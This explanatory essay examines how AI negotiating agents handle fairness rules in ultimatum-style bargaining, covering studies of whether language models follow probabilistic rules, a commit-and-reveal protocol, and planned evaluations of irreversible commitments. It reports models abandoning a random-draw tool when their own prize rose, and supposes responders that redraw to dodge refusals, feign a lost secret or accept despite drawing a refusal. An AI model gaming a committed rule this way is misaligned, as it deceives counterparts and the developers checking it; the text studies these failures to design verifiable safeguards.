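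Telling both sides to be fair doesn't make their first claims compatible. *Sharing the Road* (2026) describes two driving agents with this instruction whose first claims added up to more than was available, and who gradually lowered them until they could agree. In another negotiation, one side lowered its claim while the other raised its own by about as much, so the total stayed too high for all five rounds. A responder with a graded rule would sometimes accept a claim in such a case, whereas two hard cutoffs would guarantee failure unless one side changed its position.

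None of these failure rates measures the harm done by a small disagreement about fairness. The agents had different roles and bargained over several rounds, and nobody controlled how far apart their standards were. The much higher failure rate in traffic could come from the task, the models or the prompts.

### Can a language model follow a graded rule?

A graded responder has to refuse a 52:48 split about once in every 26 offers. Language models pick their words partly at random, which might make this easier for them. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this in November 2026 by asking six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%.

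Without a source of random numbers, the models nearly always chose the likelier letter, and reasoning made their choices more predictable. When allowed to reason first, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B chose it every time the probabilities were unequal. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning did so in 46 of 3,840.

A responder that always takes the more likely action turns a graded rule into a hard cutoff. It accepts whenever the formula gives an acceptance probability above one half. When f is one half, this means it accepts any demand below (1 + m)/(1 + 2m).

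| Margin m | Highest demand the model would accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | practically the whole pie |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.57 |

Such a responder would accept the laboratories' honest 52:48 offer, but with a margin of 0.1 it would also accept 91:9 every time. A developer who gave a model the formula and checked only small disagreements would think the rule worked well, but a proposer who tried larger demands would soon discover that the model accepted them too.

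Showing the models their past choices created a different pattern. When Foster asked for a one-in-three chance, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-choice sequences. Independent draws would have produced that count in only about 12. At even odds, five of the six models switched letters in at least 80% of consecutive decisions. If a responder accepted and refused in this way, a proposer who had just been refused could safely make a greedy offer next.

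A random-number tool largely solved the problem. Haiku's average error fell from 16.8 percentage points to 2.1, and Gemma 4's fell from 17.6 to 0.9. The remaining errors are about as large as chance alone would produce.

But the models had nothing to gain by ignoring the draw in that task. In a separate game with payoffs, an unpredictable player does best against a clever opponent, yet some models stopped using the tool when one of their own prizes rose. Gemma 4 used it in 7% of decisions in the versions with larger prizes. It often worked out the correct odds and then gave a reason for choosing a single action. Foster estimates that an informed opponent could gain 4% to 14% by exploiting the four models that used the tool inconsistently or played poorly with it. For Haiku and Luna, the estimated gain was indistinguishable from zero.

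The temptation in the ultimatum game is stronger, because a responder that draws a refusal always loses something by carrying it out. It could also draw again, since Foster let the models request up to four random numbers for each decision. A responder that used all four attempts to avoid refusing a 6:4 split would refuse only once in 1,296 offers, instead of once in six. The accurate results with the tool suggest that the models didn't do this when nothing was at stake, but we can't infer from them what a responder would do with $4 on offer.

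### A draw that both sides can check

Ordinary software can make the draw outside the model, and a commit-and-reveal protocol lets the proposer check it. The responder first publishes its curve, including f and m, so it can't change the odds later. For example, the curve might accept a 52:48 split with probability 0.9615.

1. The responder's software randomly picks a secret number from 0 to 9,999, say 7,316. It adds a long random string and publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the two together.
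2. The proposer sends its 52:48 offer along with a number of its own, say 2,401.
3. The responder reveals 7,316 and the random string, and the proposer checks that they match the fingerprint.
4. Both add the two numbers, subtracting 10,000 if the total is 10,000 or more. The responder accepts if the result is below 9,615. Here it is 9,717, so the responder refuses.

Without the random string, a computer could find the secret by trying all 10,000 numbers. Neither agent can steer the result, because the responder commits to its number before it sees the proposer's, and the proposer sends its number before it sees the responder's. The result is fair as long as at least one of them picks at random.

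A responder that dislikes the result could pretend to have lost its secret number, so the rules should treat a failure to reveal it as a refusal. The responder could also draw a refusal and accept anyway. The protocol doesn't prevent this, but it lets anyone watching prove that the responder ignored the rule. A responder that accepted every 52:48 split would draw a refusal, and so expose itself, after 26 offers on average. The developer can prevent the breach by having the software send the refusal without asking the model again.

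### Evaluating commitments that rule out compromise

A model might also advise its user, or instruct another agent, to make a demand that leaves no room for compromise. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to look for this behavior as part of its 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which include agreeing on a milder outcome in case talks fail.

The planned evaluations of behaviour and reasoning would check whether a model endorses irreversible commitments that rule out such improvements, even at a user's request, and whether it suggests an improvement when one is clearly advisable. They would also look for models that misunderstand the idea, make plain mistakes about the other side's incentives, are overconfident about disputed theory, or make important commitments without using the time and tools they have to learn more. The tests would start with conversations, then move on to negotiations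 between agents that delegate to other agents, and then to more realistic simulations.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to focus on clear mistakes, because discouraging commitments in general could do harm. A model trained to avoid commitments might delay one that would have made compromise possible.

The agenda reports, as an anecdotal impression, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even with a lot of background material. It also predicts that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains how to carry out the work and decide which answers are unambiguously bad. Neither document gives a failure rate.

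### Testing the two rules against each other

None of these studies compared how AI agents given a graded rule fared with how agents given a hard cutoff did. Baumann's 2022 thesis proposed a graded approach for learning agents called Gradual Tit-for-Tat. An agent estimates how cooperative its partner is and roughly matches that level, which allows some cooperation where full cooperation isn't possible. The thesis leaves further work on the method to later research.

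Researchers could make the missing comparison by changing the coin game slightly. The inequality-averse standard subtracts a penalty from the total, and the experimenter chooses the penalty's weight. At a weight of zero, this standard is identical to the one that maximises the total, so researchers could train agents whose standards differ by as little as they like. They could then compare the existing sharp punishment with one that grows with the offence. If the earlier calculations carry over, pairs with similar weights should lose only a little under graded punishment, but should sometimes lose nearly everything under sharp punishment.

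A test with language models would be cheaper but would need many repetitions, because a graded responder rarely refuses a 52:48 split. The experimenter could learn more from each offer by recording the random draw as well as the answer.
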